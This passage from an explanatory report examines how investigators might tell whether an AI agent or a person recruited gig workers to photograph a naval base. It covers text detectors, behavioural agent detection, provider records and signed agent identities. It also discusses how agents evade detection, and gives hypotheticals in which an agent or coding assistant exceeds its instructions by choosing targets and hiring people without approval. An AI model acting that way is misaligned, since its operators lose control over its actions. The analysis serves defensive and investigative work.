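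Kirichenko also found that detection methods can disagree about whether a change in instructions makes AI writing more or less machine-like. The same AI models did the same writing tasks under different instructions. After one change of instructions, three methods scored the texts as less machine-like, while the fourth, which used another AI model as a judge, scored them as more machine-like. An investigator who tried several detectors and kept the most convenient result could therefore support either conclusion.

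Having many messages from one client helps less than it might seem. At a false positive rate of 3 percent, a detector would wrongly flag about nine of 300 short messages written by a person. The errors also tend to repeat, because a detector that misclassifies someone's formal style once will probably do so again. A detector's results are more useful if investigators can first test it on messages that the same suspect is known to have written without AI.

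Some researchers are trying to detect more than whether a human or a machine wrote a text. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) tested a system that also recognises human text that a machine has translated or paraphrased. This could help identify a person who uses AI as a writing tool. But even correctly finding that a model wrote the messages wouldn't show who chose the driver, because a human officer could have copied the words from a chatbot, or an AI agent could have sent them by itself.

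### How the client used the website

The platform may have better evidence if it recorded how the client behaved on its pages. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with 56 university students on a purpose-built test website. The site recorded their typing, scrolling and mouse movements while they booked a flight, shopped and took part in a forum.

The students typed more slowly and much less evenly than the agents, several of which pasted in whole blocks of text. The agents also scrolled in jumps. A classifier trained on this behaviour told the students and each of the seven agents apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.999. A classifier that used only browser and computer settings scored 0.82. Bot detection from Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, caught only one of the seven.

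That near-perfect score comes from testing the classifier on agents that were also in its training data. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. The test set also contained only about 109 human sessions, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 3 percent.

Other researchers have found similar differences. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) describes how an agent pauses while the model selects its next actions, then carries them out in a rapid burst. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses the timing of requests, connection data and behaviour on the page to identify which agent is visiting. It also tests how agents respond to page elements such as a button that appears only when the mouse passes over it. If investigators could identify the product, they would know which company might hold the agent's records.

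Telling an AI agent from a simpler program is harder. In a test for *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), one classifier mistook 47 visits by rule-following bots for visits by AI agents, and another mistook 46. According to the study, the timing of a visitor's requests is also an unreliable indicator because it is easy to alter.

Investigators can use these methods only if the platform recorded the behaviour at the time. A job posted through a programmatic channel involves no typing or mouse movement on a page, but investigators may have the timing of chat replies instead. If a client sends long, specific answers to 20 drivers within seconds at 4 a.m., software is almost certainly writing them, but a person may still have decided what the drivers should do.

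### Records from platforms, hosts and AI companies

Investigators learn much more from records of how the account was operated. The platform can usually show which channel posted the job, where the client logged in from and whether anyone opened the photographs. The hosting company that rented out the server can identify who paid for it and may be able to provide a copy of the program that ran on it.

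The company that runs the AI model may hold the most informative records, including the operator's instructions, the messages the model wrote and the tools it used. These records may show whether the operator chose the target, for example by typing "hire someone to photograph this gate", or typed a general request and left the agent to choose. They may also show whether a person approved each message before it was sent.

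These records may be incomplete or unavailable. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a compromise of Mexican government systems and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used OpenAI models together with Claude. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would necessarily have seen the whole operation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that attackers could run an open-source model on private equipment, in which case no AI company would have a record. Investigators would then have to find and seize the machine.

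Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for AI and cloud companies to report suspicious agents, and an international exchange where the companies could pool what they have seen. Both were designed for cyberattacks. A model provider may notice an agent breaking into a network, but is unlikely to report one that asks a driver for a photograph. For recruitment, the exchange would probably be most useful after investigators had identified an account and could ask several companies about it.

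### Verifiable identities for AI agents

An agent could also identify itself from the start. Under Web Bot Auth, an emerging system that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests. The operator keeps a secret key that creates the signature, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever controls the secret key made the request.

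On a gig platform, this could replace the unreliable "human" label with a verified link to a registered operator. If the agent then ordered suspicious photographs, investigators would know whom to ask for its records.

The system is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues point out that malicious operators can avoid identifying themselves. A missing signature is therefore not evidence that a client is human. But if most honest agents had signatures, investigators could concentrate on accounts that behaved like software but lacked one.

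Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or encourage operators of critical infrastructure to adopt permanent, verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with their systems. Investigators could then match one agent's activity across several organisations. They also call for investment in technology to protect privacy, since the same matching could track lawful activity. The proposal would not help the naval base if an agent ordered photographs through a gig platform. The agent would never connect to the base's computers, so the platform would have to check the identifier.

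A signature doesn't prove that an AI made the decisions, either. A person with access to the key could write the request themselves, and a thief could use a stolen key. Even a genuine signature from a genuine agent doesn't show why its operator wanted the photographs.

### A case with strong signs of automation

GroundAssist, the RentAHuman system that paid people to phone a library, shows the limits of this evidence. It posted through the API, and its busiest account posted at a median interval of 61 seconds. Software was almost certainly running the process, given that speed and the addresses it used to collect results. But Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't tell who wanted the library's opening hours or why. The system could have been a developer's test of a service that checks business listings.

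Now suppose investigators find the same pattern behind the three photographs of the naval base's gate. The hosting company's records lead to a small mapping firm, and the AI company supplies the agent's full history. The history begins with an employee's instruction to keep a map of coastal sites up to date and hire local people where necessary. The agent chose the gate, wrote the adverts and picked the drivers without any person approving these steps.

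This is strong evidence of an AI handler, but the agent's history would look the same under at least three explanations. The firm may have wanted an ordinary map, with the gate as one landmark among many. The agent may have gone further than the firm intended, since the employee never mentioned military sites. Or a client working for a foreign service may have ordered the map because it expected the agent to include the base.

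To tell these explanations apart, investigators have to look at what people did before and after the agent ran. They can ask the firm who commissioned the map, trace that client's payment and read the emails in which client and firm agreed on the area to cover. What the client did with the photographs may be even more revealing. If the client downloaded only the three pictures of the gate and ignored 200 others, the map was probably a pretext. If nobody opened any of the photographs, the agent may have ordered them without any person wanting them.

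RentAHuman's "Cursor Agent" account posted seven jobs for software development and design, apparently from inside a programming tool. Mehta and Deshkumar think that a coding assistant could hire people without the developer's knowledge, but they could not rule out a person behind these posts. Investigators could start by asking the developer, who might not know about the jobs or might produce the instruction that led to them.

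### The costs of naming the wrong kind of handler

If investigators wrongly decide that the handler is an AI, a human handler may escape. They might seize a server and close the account while the officer who chose the target switches to another account. They would also miss the chance to follow the officer to other proxies or persuade one of his colleagues to talk. A suspect could encourage the mistake by blaming the software for instructions that he wrote.

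Moltbook shows how easily people can mistake human work for an AI's. Screenshots of agents claiming to be conscious or founding a religion spread widely, but Li traced none of the main stories to an account that clearly ran by itself. The site had also let anyone with an access key post as any registered agent, so a display name like "Claude" proves little about who wrote a post.

Wrongly assuming that the handler is human causes different problems. Investigators may spend months looking for an officer who doesn't exist, or treat 20 invented personas as 20 conspirators. They may also suspect the AI agent's operator of ordering something the agent did by itself. While they wait for a meeting, the agent can keep hiring people, and the companies may delete the records that would have explained its actions.

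Relying on a text detector could also harm someone unconnected to the case. Kirichenko argues that falsely accusing someone of using AI does more harm than failing to detect machine-written text, because proving authorship is harder than disputing it. A foreign business owner who translates job adverts with a chatbot could look suspicious just because the wording seems artificial.

A case file should therefore record separately who wrote the messages, who chose the driver and who wanted the photographs, with the evidence for each. Investigators may be almost certain that software wrote the messages without knowing who wanted the photographs. On the first day, they can ask the companies to preserve their records, which would be useful whoever the handler turned out to be. The platform can suspend the account and the base can check its camera footage before anyone knows whether the client was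 a person.
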